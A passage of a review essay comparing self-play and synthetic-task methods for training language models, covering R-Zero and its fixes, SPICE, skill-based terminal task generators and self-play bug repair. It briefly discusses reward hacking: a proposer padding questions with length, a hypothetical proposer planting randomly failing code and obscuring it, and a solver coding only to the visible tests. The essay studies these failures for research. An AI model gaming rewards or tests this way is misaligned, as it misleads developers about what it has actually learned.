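Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, trained a model with R-Zero and published some of its questions. One asks for the smallest positive integer n for which xⁿ + xⁿ⁻¹ + … + x + 1 is divisible by x⁴ + 1. The sum equals (xⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(x − 1), and the smallest positive k for which x⁴ + 1 divides xᵏ − 1 is 8, so n + 1 = 8 and the answer is 7. A solver that finds k = 8 but doesn't subtract 1 will answer 8.

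Suppose the correct answer to a question is 7, but six of the ten answers are 8, three are 7 and one is 3. The label is then 8, the question passes the filter, and the proposer's reward is about 0.8. In training, the solver answers five more times, giving 8 three times and 7 twice. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each 8 has an advantage of +0.82 and each 7 has an advantage of −1.22, and the update makes the solver more likely to repeat the mistake and less likely to reason correctly.

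If this continued, the solver might soon answer 8 nearly every time. R-Zero would then drop the question as too easy, just as it would if the solver had learned to answer it correctly.

Another question from the same run asks for the smallest n for which xⁿ + 1 is divisible by x² + x + 1, but no such n exists. If half of the solver's answers happened to give the same n, the proposer would still earn nearly the full reward, and that wrong answer would become the label.

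Majority votes are still useful when a model's mistakes are scattered, because the correct answer can then win with well under half the votes. They fail when the model tends to make the same mistake, and training on the winning answer then reinforces it.

### Gains by iteration

The project page for *R-Zero* gives these averages on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Untrained | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
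|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.2 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 |

The later conference paper revised these scores by up to one point. Both models made at least three quarters of their gain in the first iteration. The 4B model's score fell to 46.5 in the fourth iteration. Smaller models peaked sooner, a 0.6B model at the first iteration and a 1.7B model at the second.

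R-Zero nevertheless did better in mathematics than Absolute Zero, where an interpreter checks every answer. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the 4B model scored 49.9 with R-Zero and 46.4 with Absolute Zero, and the 8B model scored 53.7 and 52.7. R-Zero trains directly on mathematics and Absolute Zero on code puzzles, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the check. It does show that a model can improve for a while on labels nobody has verified.

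One possible reason is that the solver already has abilities that almost any training of this kind would bring out. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which GRPO strengthened abilities from pre-training even when the rewards were spurious.

R-Zero also helped models that were later trained on labelled human problems. They scored up to 2.4 points higher at 4B, and 3.7 at 8B, than models trained on the human problems alone.

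### Falling label accuracy

Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three iterations and compared the majority labels with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The labels matched on 79% of questions in the first iteration, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions also got harder. The solver from the first iteration got 59% right on the first set but only 47% on the third.

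A second check, with Google's Gemini as the judge, gave lower figures of 71%, 56%, 49% and 42% over four iterations. Both sets of figures are rough estimates, because either judge can be wrong about a competition problem, but both show a steady decline. By Gemini's count, just over half of the labels were wrong in the iteration where the 4B model reached its best score.

Huang and colleagues doubt that these wrong labels are the main cause of the later fall in scores. The 0.6B model began to decline when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving at 49%. The researchers suggest that training only on self-generated questions also reduces variety and amplifies a model's biases. Their comparison shows that no single level of label accuracy triggers the decline, but larger models may just tolerate more errors.

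Using separate models to write and answer the questions also helped. When a single model did both, label accuracy fell from 63% in the first iteration to 33% in the third, and scores fell after the first iteration. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

### Longer questions, and a few human examples

In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), several of whom also developed R-Zero, examined how its questions changed during training. Their diversity score, which measures the variety of two-word sequences, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It later rose, but only as the questions became much longer, and longer text contains more distinct word pairs regardless of its subject.

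An untrained 8B model also got more of the later questions wrong. Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the questions getting longer. They describe it as reward hacking, since the proposer can make the solver's answers diverge by writing long-winded questions that need no deeper reasoning. Their evidence is that length and difficulty rose together. Shortening the questions and testing whether they became easier would have been more convincing.

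R-Few, the proposed fix, adds a small amount of human data from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web. The proposer receives zero to five human examples each time it writes a question. The solver trains on human and generated questions for which its success rate is neither very high nor very low. With R-Few, diversity and question length stayed stable.

| Training | Human questions available | 4B average | 8B average |
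|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | about 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

These averages cover nine benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. At 8B, R-Few with 5% of the human data slightly outperformed General-Reasoner, a model trained on all of it, but at 4B R-Few was 3.6 points behind. R-Few adds human examples to R-Zero, but it also prompts for questions from any school or university subject and first fine-tunes the proposer to follow the required format.

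When Yu and colleagues drew the human seed examples from a single subject, the model tended to improve most in that subject. A few thousand seed examples can therefore influence a much larger set of generated questions.

### Different words, same method

A question can look new but require the same reasoning as an earlier one. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) give the example of a farm where chickens and rabbits have 35 heads and 94 legs in total. A question about 35 motorcycles and cars with 94 wheels shares hardly any words with it, so BLEU would treat the two as different, but both lead to the equations x + y = 35 and 2x + 4y = 94.

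Li and colleagues compared each new R-Zero question with the three most similar questions from earlier iterations and asked GPT-4o whether it was a duplicate. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% during training, while R-Zero's own repetition penalty went down. The upward trend is more reliable than the 84% figure, which is probably too high because GPT-4o was prompted to count questions that use the same technique as duplicates and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt.

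R-Diverse changes both how questions are compared and which questions they are compared with. A coding model turns each question into a short program with generic variable names, and R-Diverse compares the programs instead of the wording. It also stores usable questions from every earlier iteration, and the proposer loses reward for a new question that is too close to any one of them or, on average, to the whole collection. About 30% of the solver's training questions come from this collection, so that the solver keeps training on what it learned before.

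Li and colleagues ran R-Diverse and R-Zero for five iterations. The 4B model's mathematics average was 42.6 before training. With R-Diverse, it rose every time, to 49.0, 50.1, 50.7, 51.6 and 52.6. With R-Zero, it peaked at 49.1 and fell to 42.9. The 8B model reached 56.5 with R-Diverse and ended at 53.1 with R-Zero. Removing R-Diverse's memory penalty lowered the 4B result by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing questions by their wording lowered it by 2.1.

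The 4B model's steady rise depends partly on one erratic benchmark, the 2025 AIME competition. Between the third and fourth iterations, the model's AIME score jumped from 6.3 to 16.0, while its average on the other six benchmarks fell from 58.1 to 57.6. That average then rose to 59.5 in the fifth iteration, so the overall improvement still holds.

### Curriculum collapse

Two more studies from 2026 call the same problem curriculum collapse, in which the proposer settles on a few kinds of question that reliably earn reward. Dineen and colleagues ran a variant of R-Zero three times each with a 4B and an 8B model. Most of the collapse happened between the first and second iterations, when the solver's average agreement on new questions rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the 8B model. Most of the new questions were so easy that they failed the filter, such as one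 asking how many batches it takes to bake 60 cookies on five trays that hold 12 each.

By the fifth iteration, only 510 of the roughly 8,000 questions from the 8B proposer passed the filter, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini agreed with the answers to just 163 of them. The solver's final average on six mathematics benchmarks was 39.4, barely above the untrained model's 38.9.

Dineen and colleagues responded with vocabulary dropout. For each batch, it blocks a random 15% or 25% of the tokens (words or parts of words) the proposer could use, except those it needs for formatting. Because the blocked set keeps changing, the proposer can't settle on a few fixed phrasings.

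With 25% of tokens blocked, the 8B solver's average rose to 43.8, and 1,408 questions passed the filter. For the 4B solver, blocking 15% raised the average from 38.3 to 39.3, but blocking 25% lowered it to 36.5. Much of the 8B gain comes from small competition tests with noisy scores. The ordinary run's score on one of them, AMC, has a standard error of 7.7 points.

Dropout also made the answers less reliable. In this version, the solver trains on the proposer's answer instead of the majority vote. At 8B, the share of the proposer's answers that GPT-4.1-mini judged correct fell over five iterations from 81% to 38% in the ordinary run, and from 62% to 32% with dropout. In one question, Sophie has 126 seeds and plants 34, then 58. The proposer subtracted only the first number and answered 92, but all ten of the solver's attempts gave the correct answer, 34, so a majority vote would have avoided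 the error.

To test whether variety helps when the answers are right, Dineen and colleagues had GPT-5-mini check the final question sets and kept only the questions whose answers it confirmed. They then trained a new 4B model on each set. The model trained on questions from the ordinary run scored 38.2 and the one trained on questions from the dropout run scored 41.3, compared with 30.1 before training. Variety therefore seems to help in its own right, and wrong labels can't explain the whole difference.

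To measure collapse by topic, Mishra sorted about 12,500 human-written problems from the MATH dataset into 128 clusters and assigned each generated question to the nearest one. The untrained model's questions covered 89 clusters, but R-Zero's covered 65. Of R-Zero's questions, 951 were in a single cluster consisting almost entirely of polynomial divisibility problems like the one worked through above.

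Mishra's system, Prism, rewards the proposer more for questions in clusters it has rarely visited, and keeps the visit counts from one iteration to the next. Its questions covered 107 clusters. On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, the 4B model scored 81.0 after four iterations, compared with 79.6 for R-Zero.

That is a difference of about seven problems, and it depends on the weight given to rare topics. Two of the four weights Mishra tried gave scores below R-Zero's. He describes the R-Zero baseline as his own re-implementation, but all seven of its scores are identical to those Huang and colleagues published, so differences in training or evaluation may explain some of the gap.

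R-Zero's questions narrowed in a different way in each study. Yu and colleagues saw them grow long, Dineen and colleagues saw easy word problems, and Mishra saw one algebra template repeated. A penalty for any one of these patterns might not prevent the others, which is a reason to prefer fixes that target variety more generally.

### Outside information and longer training

Only R-Few uses human questions together with their answers. Prism uses human problems as a map of topics but takes its labels from the solver's votes. R-Diverse uses no human questions but relies on two other pre-trained models to judge similarity, and vocabulary dropout adds only randomness.

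| Repair | Outside information | Length of training | Final result, R-Zero → repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Few | Human questions and answers | 100 solver steps | 53.7 → 56.7 (8B, 5% of data) |
| R-Diverse | Two other models, to compare questions | 5 iterations, 75 solver steps | 42.9 → 52.6 (4B); 53.1 → 56.5 (8B) |
| Vocabulary dropout | None | 5 iterations | 38.3 → 39.3 or 36.5 (4B); 39.4 → 43.8 (8B) |
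| Prism | Topics from human problems | 4 iterations, 80 solver steps | 79.6 → 81.0 (4B, MATH-500 only) |

The scores come from different sets of benchmarks, so they can't be compared between rows. R-Diverse provides the best evidence of sustained improvement, with gains at both model sizes through five iterations in which R-Zero declined. Yu and colleagues claim only that R-Few delays the plateau. None of the four studies shows that improvement continues over long training, since the longest run with a reported step count had 100 solver steps.

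More variety also does not correct wrong labels. In the dropout study, GPT-5-mini confirmed only 20% to 31% of the answers in the final question sets. It could check them because it was much stronger than the models being trained. A developer training the strongest model available would have no stronger model to do this and would need another source of answers, such as documents that already contain them.

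## SPICE and tasks drawn from documents

A document can supply an answer that a model did not have to work out itself. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses web documents this way to train small models by self-play. A single model acts as both proposer and solver, as in Absolute Zero. The proposer reads a passage and writes a question and answer based on it, and the solver has to answer without seeing the passage.

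### Why the solver doesn't see the passage

When the proposer and the solver know the same things, as in R-Zero, the proposer can't easily write a question that is too hard for the solver and still give the right answer. Hiding the passage from the solver lets the proposer ask about things it could not have recalled itself. The proposer's answer is also based on the passage instead of a majority vote, so a mistake that most of the solver's attempts share doesn't become the label.

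Liu and colleagues give an example based on a passage about the scale of the solar system. The passage includes the diameters of the Sun (1,391,000 km) and the Moon (3,475 km) and the distance from the Earth to the Sun (149,600,000 km). After 50 training steps, the proposer generated a question about the diameter of the Moon. After 480 steps, it generated a question about the distance from an alien planet to a star the size of the Sun, given that the planet's moon is 3,475 km wide, orbits at 374,000 km and exactly covers the star. Two objects look equally large if their diameters are in the same ratio as their distances, so the answer is 374,000 × 1,391,000 / 3,475, or about 149.7 million km. The nearest of the four options is 149.6 million.

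The passage is a much better check on the early question than on the later one. It confirms that the Moon is 3,475 km wide, but it doesn't mention an alien planet. The proposer had to choose a distance for the moon that would give the known figure as the answer, and only the proposer's own reasoning supports that choice. The more reasoning a question needs, the less the document guarantees the answer. Liu and colleagues argue that documents keep the answers factual, but they do not report how many of the answers are correct.

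### The reward for a good question

The solver attempts each valid question eight times. If p is the share of attempts that match the proposer's answer, the proposer's reward is

reward = exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02).

The proposer's reward is 1 if the solver succeeds in four of eight attempts, 0.82 for two or six successes, 0.37 for one or seven, and 0.04 for none or eight. The proposer loses 0.1 for a badly formatted question. The solver earns 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise. Training uses a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by its standard deviation.

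In multiple-choice questions, which make up part of the training, the formula can reward obscure trivia. If the proposer asks for an obscure date from the passage and the solver can only guess among four options, the solver will be right a quarter of the time and the proposer's expected reward will be about 0.68. Such a question can therefore earn the proposer nearly as much reward as a good reasoning problem. The prompt discourages these questions by requiring several steps of reasoning and all the context the solver needs, but the reward does not enforce those requirements.

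SPICE has no penalty for repetition either. Mishra notes that it relies on the text for variety instead of an explicit diversity signal. Starting from a new passage each time should help prevent the curriculum collapse that affected R-Zero.

### Results with and without documents

The corpus contained 20,000 documents, half on mathematics and half on other subjects. Liu and colleagues trained four models for 640 steps and averaged their scores on seven mathematics and four general reasoning benchmarks. They also tested a fixed 32-billion-parameter proposer that wrote questions from the same documents.

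| Starting model | Untrained | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed 32B proposer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

The comparison with the fixed proposer is the most informative because both methods used the same documents and the same number of attempts per question. SPICE scored 1.9 to 4.2 points higher, although its proposer was a much smaller model. Adapting the questions to the solver seems to have mattered more than having a stronger model write them. In a separate test, a solver frozen at step 200 passed 55% of the questions written by the proposer at that step, but only 35% of those written by the proposer at the end of training.

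To measure the effect of the documents, Liu and colleagues trained the 4B model by self-play without them. It scored 40.7, compared with 43.9 for SPICE in the same experiment and 35.8 for the untrained model. Documents therefore helped, but self-play without them achieved more than half of SPICE's improvement.

At least some of the published scores may be copying errors, so the size of SPICE's lead is uncertain. For OctoThinker-8B, seven of SPICE's eleven scores equal the best score among the other methods to one decimal place, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced SPICE's reward with Absolute Zero's, and the resulting scores match those of the full Absolute Zero system on all eleven benchmarks.

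The subject of the documents affected what the model learned. The 4B model averaged 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning when trained with mathematical documents alone, compared with 44.4 and 37.0 with the other documents alone. Mixing the two gave more balanced results, but not better ones overall. Liu and colleagues conclude that the mixture is best overall, and they give 43.2 as the overall average for mathematical documents alone. However, the eleven scores behind that figure average 45.0, slightly more than the mixture's 44.9.

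### Documents that explain how to do something

SPICE produces questions with short answers. Tasks for training an agent that operates software need a source that describes actions. Many earlier datasets started from API specifications, which list the functions a program offers and the inputs each one accepts. *Terminal-World* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists seven such datasets. One, APIGen, contains 60,000 examples covering 3,673 tools. A specification shows how to call a function but usually not why someone would call it or what they would do next.

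Agent skills come closer to describing a whole piece of work. A skill is a folder of written instructions for a type of task, often with scripts, templates and reference files, that an agent can load when needed. People publish skills in libraries such as ClawHub. *Skill2Env* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) downloaded more than 47,000 skills and kept just over 3,000 that had a clear practical use, could run in a Linux sandbox, and needed only data and services that the pipeline could provide. It produced 2,963 tasks from them.

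Turning even a good skill into a task takes much more work, so Xu and colleagues described 100 "difficulty patterns", such as spreading the evidence over several files or including an outdated record that looks current. For each skill, an agent running the model Kimi K3 chooses patterns that fit and drafts a blueprint that sets out the goal, the facts, what the solver must discover for itself, and the criteria for success. The agent then builds the files, the instruction and the verifier from the blueprint.

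### From a page about Docling to an audit

One of the skills explains how to use Docling, a command-line program that converts documents to text and reads scanned images. Skill2Env turned that skill into a task for a finance analyst who must check a consultancy's invoices.

| Part of the task | What the skill contains | What the pipeline had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Instructions for converting documents and reading scans | A setup script that installs a fixed version of Docling |
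| Goal | Nothing | Check one quarter's invoices and work out any refund |
| Files | Nothing | Ten files, including a contract, invoices, receipts and a payment ledger |
| Rules | Nothing | Daily rates, a limit of 24 paid days, a €40 taxi limit and 21% VAT |
| Traps | Nothing | A price rise that starts only the following year, and an invoice from an earlier project |
| Correct answer | Nothing | A refund of €995.83 |
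| Verifier | Nothing | Five weighted criteria |

The consultancy charged eight days at €450 instead of €420, which is €240 too much. It claimed €52 for a taxi that cost €39, another €13. It also billed 26 days, two more than the contract allows, which adds €570 at €285 a day. These errors total €823, or €995.83 with VAT.

Code checks four of the criteria, which cover the extracted invoice lines and calculated totals and make up 75% of the score. A language model grades a memo explaining the errors, which makes up the other 25%.

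The pipeline supplied the contract, so it could also set the correct answer. But it could leave out a rule that the answer depends on. The contract here requires the analyst to remove the cheapest days first. Without that clause, a solver could reasonably remove two of the senior consultant's days at €420 each and get €840 instead of €570. The verifier would reject that answer, and nothing in the Docling skill would reveal the problem. Xu and colleagues have another agent compare the task and its scores with the blueprint after an attempt, but that agent is also a model and could miss the omission.

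Skill2Env makes a task harder whenever the solver scores above 0.7, so it revised the audit after the solver got full marks on the first version. An agent studies the attempt, identifies what was too easy, and revises the blueprint, files and verifier together. On 500 tasks revised twice this way, the share of attempts with full marks fell from 48% to 15%, and the average attempt grew from 26 turns to 39.

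### Fine-tuning on 1,500 rollouts

Xu and colleagues had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, attempt the tasks. They kept 1,500 rollouts that scored above 0.9 and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on them. They tested the fine-tuned model on seven benchmarks built by others.

| Benchmark | Skill tested | Before | After | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 44.9 | 58.4 | 78.7 |
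| SWE-bench Multilingual | Fixing bugs in repositories | 63.3 | 71.0 | 76.0 |
| SkillsBench | Using skills | 32.5 | 46.9 | 53.8 |
| Claw-Eval | Autonomous tasks | 55.8 | 61.3 | 49.3 |
| τ³-Banking | Customer support in banking | 10.7 | 15.1 | 30.3 |
| AutomationBench | Work across several applications | 10.3 | 17.7 | 36.3 |
| VitaBench | Interactive services | 38.9 | 44.8 | 56.3 |
| Average | | 36.6 | 45.0 | 54.4 |

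The model improved on all seven, a strong result for so few examples. Much of the gain could come from imitating a better model, though, and Xu and colleagues did not test this by fine-tuning on the same teacher's rollouts from other tasks. Two results suggest that the tasks also contributed. The model improved on Claw-Eval even though it was already better than its teacher there. And when Xu and colleagues trained separately on 500 rollouts from each stage of revision, the average score was 40.6 with the original tasks, 42.5 after one revision and 42.9 after two. The teacher and the number of rollouts were the same each time, but rollouts on the harder tasks were probably longer and so provided more text to learn from.

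Because this was fine-tuning, the result is only weak evidence that the verifiers would hold up under reinforcement learning.

### Terminal-World and SkillSynth

Terminal-World produces simpler tasks at a much lower cost. It pairs a skill with a short description of a person who might need it, and a model writes the task, files and tests. Cheng and colleagues made 5,723 environments, each with one rollout, for about $0.17 apiece. A 32B model fine-tuned on them scored 31.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 27.0 for a same-size model trained on 490,000 examples from another pipeline.

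The tasks were cheap to make, but their tests may be less reliable as a result. Terminal-World checks that the tests run and that they fail before any work is done, but not that a correct solution passes. Cheng and colleagues showed four other models 300 attempts that had failed the tests, and by majority vote the models judged that 68% had completed the task. Those models might be too lenient, since they read only the instruction and the transcript. But if they are right, the teacher's true success rate was about 80%, not the reported 40%, and the tasks were much easier than they seemed.

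*Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillSynth, which runs each task's tests against a reference solution. A model infers the situation each skill requires and the situation it produces, then links skills that can follow one another. Each task is based on a chain of up to seven skills. The 3,560 finished tasks cost an average of $27.30 each.

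Fan and colleagues compared these chains with two other ways of using the same pool of skills. A 32B model scored 21.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after training on tasks built from single skills, 25.8 with random combinations, and 29.6 with linked chains. The error margins of the last two scores overlap, but the advantage over single skills is clear. A generator can therefore produce better tasks from a fixed set of seeds by combining them, which suggests that the number of seeds understates what a library can supply.

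Mismatches between instructions and tests remained a problem. Of the tasks that failed SkillSynth's final quality review, 77% had tests that required more or less than the instruction did. Fan and colleagues kept these tasks for fine-tuning but excluded them from reinforcement learning. To avoid such mismatches, *FACET*, another 2026 system, builds the environment first and then bases the instructions, solutions and tests on the environment's actual state.

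### Wrong and outdated pages

If a passage contains a wrong date, SPICE can treat that date as the correct answer and penalize a solver that gives the true one. The scoring offers some protection, because the proposer receives almost no reward for a question that the solver never answers as expected. This protection is weaker if the error is common and the solver sometimes repeats it.

Running the software exposes some mistakes in skills. A command that no longer exists will fail in the sandbox, and fixing the software version keeps a working task from breaking later. But a task can run without errors even if it relies on outdated advice, such as an old security setting or an accounting rule that has since changed. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues measured how many of their sources were wrong or out of date, so the size of this problem is unclear.

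Cheng and colleagues tested whether skills contain useful guidance. On 500 Terminal-World tasks, their teacher succeeded 39.6% of the time with step-by-step advice drawn from the skill and 27.6% without it. But the skills had also shaped the tasks, so the advice was bound to fit them, and the result doesn't show that the same advice would be right in a real workplace.

### Questions answerable from memory

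A SPICE solver does not see the document, so it can only answer from memory, by reasoning or by guessing. Some reliance on memory is unavoidable, and even the alien eclipse question requires the solver to know the diameter of the Sun. A solver could also answer that question without any calculation by recognizing the correct option as the real distance from the Earth to the Sun.

The reward discourages questions that the solver always gets right, and the frozen solver's pass rate fell, which confirms that questions became harder. But harder questions could require more reasoning or just more obscure facts. Liu and colleagues show examples of better reasoning, but they don't measure how many questions a solver could answer by recall alone. A direct test would be to change the numbers in each question and check whether the solver's accuracy dropped.

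A related concern with skills is that a model might learn to follow instructions without learning to do the work. Xu and colleagues have some evidence against this. On SkillsBench, their model gained 14.3 points when the software loaded skills automatically and 10.4 when it didn't. The skill files were still available in the second case, so the test reduces the model's reliance on them but does not eliminate it.

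### Know-how that nobody wrote down

The most serious objection to using documentation as a source is that it omits much of what skilled people know. An experienced analyst might know which charges a supplier will dispute, when an error is too small to pursue, and when to telephone before sending a formal claim. If no document covers this, a generator has to guess or leave it out. The resulting task may be a simplified version of the job, like the Docling audit, in which every rule is in a file and every error has an exact value.

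The gap may be smaller than it looks. A model may have learned some of this knowledge from the emails, forum posts and case studies in its training data. People also write new skills to record how they work, and a generator can use these as they appear. Skill2Env's tasks already span 25 fields, and software engineering, the largest, accounts for only 11% of the tasks. But they only cover fields where somebody has published a skill that runs in a Linux sandbox, which excludes a great deal of work.

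These experiments don't directly support either side of this argument. The improvement on seven outside benchmarks shows that training on skills carries over to other tasks, but those tasks also have written instructions and definite scoring. A better test would compare a model trained on tasks from documentation with one trained on tasks written by practitioners, using new tasks that other practitioners write and judge in their own fields.

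## Self-play SWE-RL and tasks made from real code

A code repository gives a generator something to run, in addition to the facts or instructions that a document can provide. People wrote the code for their own purposes, so its complications are real, and many projects include hundreds of tests that their maintainers wrote to catch mistakes. A model can therefore create a repair task by deliberately breaking a working project, with the tests as the verifier and the original code as a reference solution.

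Bugs that people reported and fixed are harder to collect. SWE-bench, the best-known set of repository tasks, uses only code changes that both resolve a reported issue and alter the project's tests. Few changes do both, and each task needs the project as it was at the time, with compatible libraries.

### Planting bugs in bulk

Yang, Lieret and colleagues reversed this order in *SWE-smith* (2025). They built one working copy of each of 128 Python projects, then planted many bugs in each copy. An agent installed each project, and a person spent about eight minutes checking the installation and writing code to read the test results. A bug became a task if it made at least one passing test fail.

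| How the bug arises | Attempts that broke a test | Tasks | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model adds a bug to a function | 56.0% | 17,887 | 5.7 |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 4,173 | 8.8 |
| A program alters code at random, such as by deleting a loop | 40.2% | 15,641 | 8.6 |
| A model undoes a past change | 33.8% | 2,344 | 9.2 |
| A program combines several of these bugs | 96.9% | 10,092 | – |

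The last column gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that a 7B model solved after fine-tuning on the same number of rollouts for each method. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 SWE-bench tasks screened by human engineers. Asking a model to introduce a bug gave the worst training data. The other three scores are too close to rank, so random alterations, which need no model, were about as useful as a model's rewrites.

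The 50,137 tasks cost $1,360, or less than three cents each, and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time. The money covered model-written bug reports for only about 10,000 of the tasks. Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned a 32B Qwen model on 5,016 successful rollouts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which raised its SWE-bench Verified score from 6.8% to 40.2%.

With rollouts fixed at 700, scores also rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of projects, between 4 and 100 projects. More bugs in the same project do not fully replace more projects.

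It is less clear how planted bugs compare with real ones. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on SWE-smith gave slightly worse results than fine-tuning with the same method on SWE-Gym, which contains real issues, even though SWE-smith has about 20 times as many tasks. Yang and colleagues found the opposite with about 500 rollouts from each dataset (28.2% for SWE-smith and 20.6% for SWE-Gym), but their two models used different agent software.

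### A bug in five files

SWE-smith's tasks don't change as the solver improves, and a stronger model has to supply the rollouts. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, mainly at Meta, 2025) removes both limits by training one model to plant bugs as the proposer and repair them as the solver. The model receives a container image with a project and its libraries but no bug reports or test commands, so it has to work out how to run the tests.

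Suppose the project is a small library that converts text such as "2h 30m" into seconds and back. The proposer deletes the code that reads minutes from one file and the code that prints them from another. It has to submit five files:

| File | Purpose | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Test script | Runs the chosen tests | Runs 50 tests |
| List of test files | Names the files to restore before scoring | The tests for reading and printing |
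| Parser | Turns the test output into a pass or fail for each test | 44 passed, 6 failed |
| Bug patch | Breaks the code | Deletes the handling of minutes |
| Test-weakening patch | Hides the bug | Loosens the six failing tests so that they pass |

The solver starts with the broken code and the weakened tests. It receives the reverse of the patch that weakened the tests, which shows the stricter tests, and a fixed instruction to make the code pass them. Before the solver starts, the system deletes the project's version history, which contains the correct code. It also restores the original test files before scoring, so the solver can't pass by editing them.

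The solver can still read the tests and could write code that handles only the cases they cover. Wei and colleagues did not observe this, but they suggest keeping some tests hidden in future.

### Seven checks on a planted bug

Before the solver sees a bug, the system runs the proposer's files to confirm that:

1. The listed test files exist in the original project and include every file that the weakening patch changes.
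2. The parser reliably reads the test output.
3. Enough tests pass on the original code.
4. The bug changes at least a minimum number of files.
5. The bug makes enough of the passing tests fail.
6. The weakening patch makes some of the failing tests pass.
7. Every changed file contributes to the bug.

For the last check, the system restores one file at a time while leaving the others broken. Each restoration must make at least one failing test pass. In the example, restoring the reading code makes the reading tests pass, and restoring the printing code makes the printing tests pass, so the bug is valid.

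This rule excludes some bugs that would make good tasks. If every failing test converted text to seconds and back again, each would need both files to be correct, so restoring only one file would fix none of them. The system would reject the bug even though both changes matter. The rule therefore favours bugs whose parts can be repaired separately.

### Failed repairs and rewards

A failed repair can become a new task. Suppose the solver restores the handling of minutes but makes "2h" return 2 instead of 7,200. The system then starts another task from this faulty repair, with the same tests. Such second-order bugs resemble the mistakes developers make, whereas a deletion mostly requires the solver to rebuild missing code. Wei and colleagues stop at the second order because later rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

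The solver earns 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. If s is the share of attempts that repair the bug, the proposer's reward is

reward = −1 if the bug fails a check, −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise.

With eight attempts, the proposer receives a reward of 0.775 if one succeeds and 0.1 if four do. For valid bugs, the reward is Absolute Zero's multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8, so it favours the same true pass rate of about 26%.

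When Wei and colleagues ignored the solve rate and rewarded the proposer only for passing the checks, the results were almost as good. They suspect that the solve rate, a single number from eight attempts, gives the proposer too little information about what makes a bug hard.

The instructions to the proposer had a clearer effect. A plain request for bugs mostly produced one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and gave the weakest training. Asking the proposer to delete substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing deletions with reversals of past changes worked best.

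### Gains over human-written issues

Wei and colleagues started from a 32B version of Meta's Code World Model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. After 150 training steps, self-play raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 harder tasks. They also trained the same starting model in the same container images on human-written issues and their tests. The self-play model scored higher on both benchmarks throughout training, even though the benchmarks use English bug reports and it had never trained on any.

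The size of that lead is uncertain because Wei and colleagues plot it without giving figures and put the standard error of such comparisons at around 2 points on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) says that many of the benchmark's tests reject correct fixes and that leading models saw some of the solutions in training.

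Self-play's advantage may come partly from generating new tasks as the model improves, rather than from planted bugs being better than real ones. Training only on repairing a fixed set of bugs from earlier self-play worked less well than full self-play. Training only on planting bugs made the model worse at repairing them.

Wei and colleagues tried training on just 23 images of the projects used in the benchmarks, with code that predated the test tasks. This did no better than training on a larger set of other projects, probably because 23 images offered too little variety. Together with SWE-smith's results, this suggests that the number of distinct projects matters even when a model can plant any number of bugs.

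Self-play training eventually became unstable and the model produced gibberish, which prevented Wei and colleagues from scaling it up further. In theory, the proposer could also maximize its reward without teaching the solver anything, by adding code that fails at random about three quarters of the time and then scrambling the project so thoroughly that the solver could never find that code. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how far the proposer moves from its original instructions and using a wide range of real code.

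### A terminal task in five stages

Many command-line jobs, such as configuring a network or processing data files, don't come with a repository full of tests. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteCoder-Terminal*, had models write every part of such tasks. They chose ten subject areas, including security, data science and games, and wrote a prompt for each. Each prompt ends with a marker that opens the user's turn, so the model continues by writing a request a user might make. They used a second prompt to filter out requests that are vague, need unavailable hardware or would take too long.

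Suppose the model writes a request to clean up a shop's order records and calculate its revenue. Five agents then turn this into a task:

| Stage | What the agent writes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
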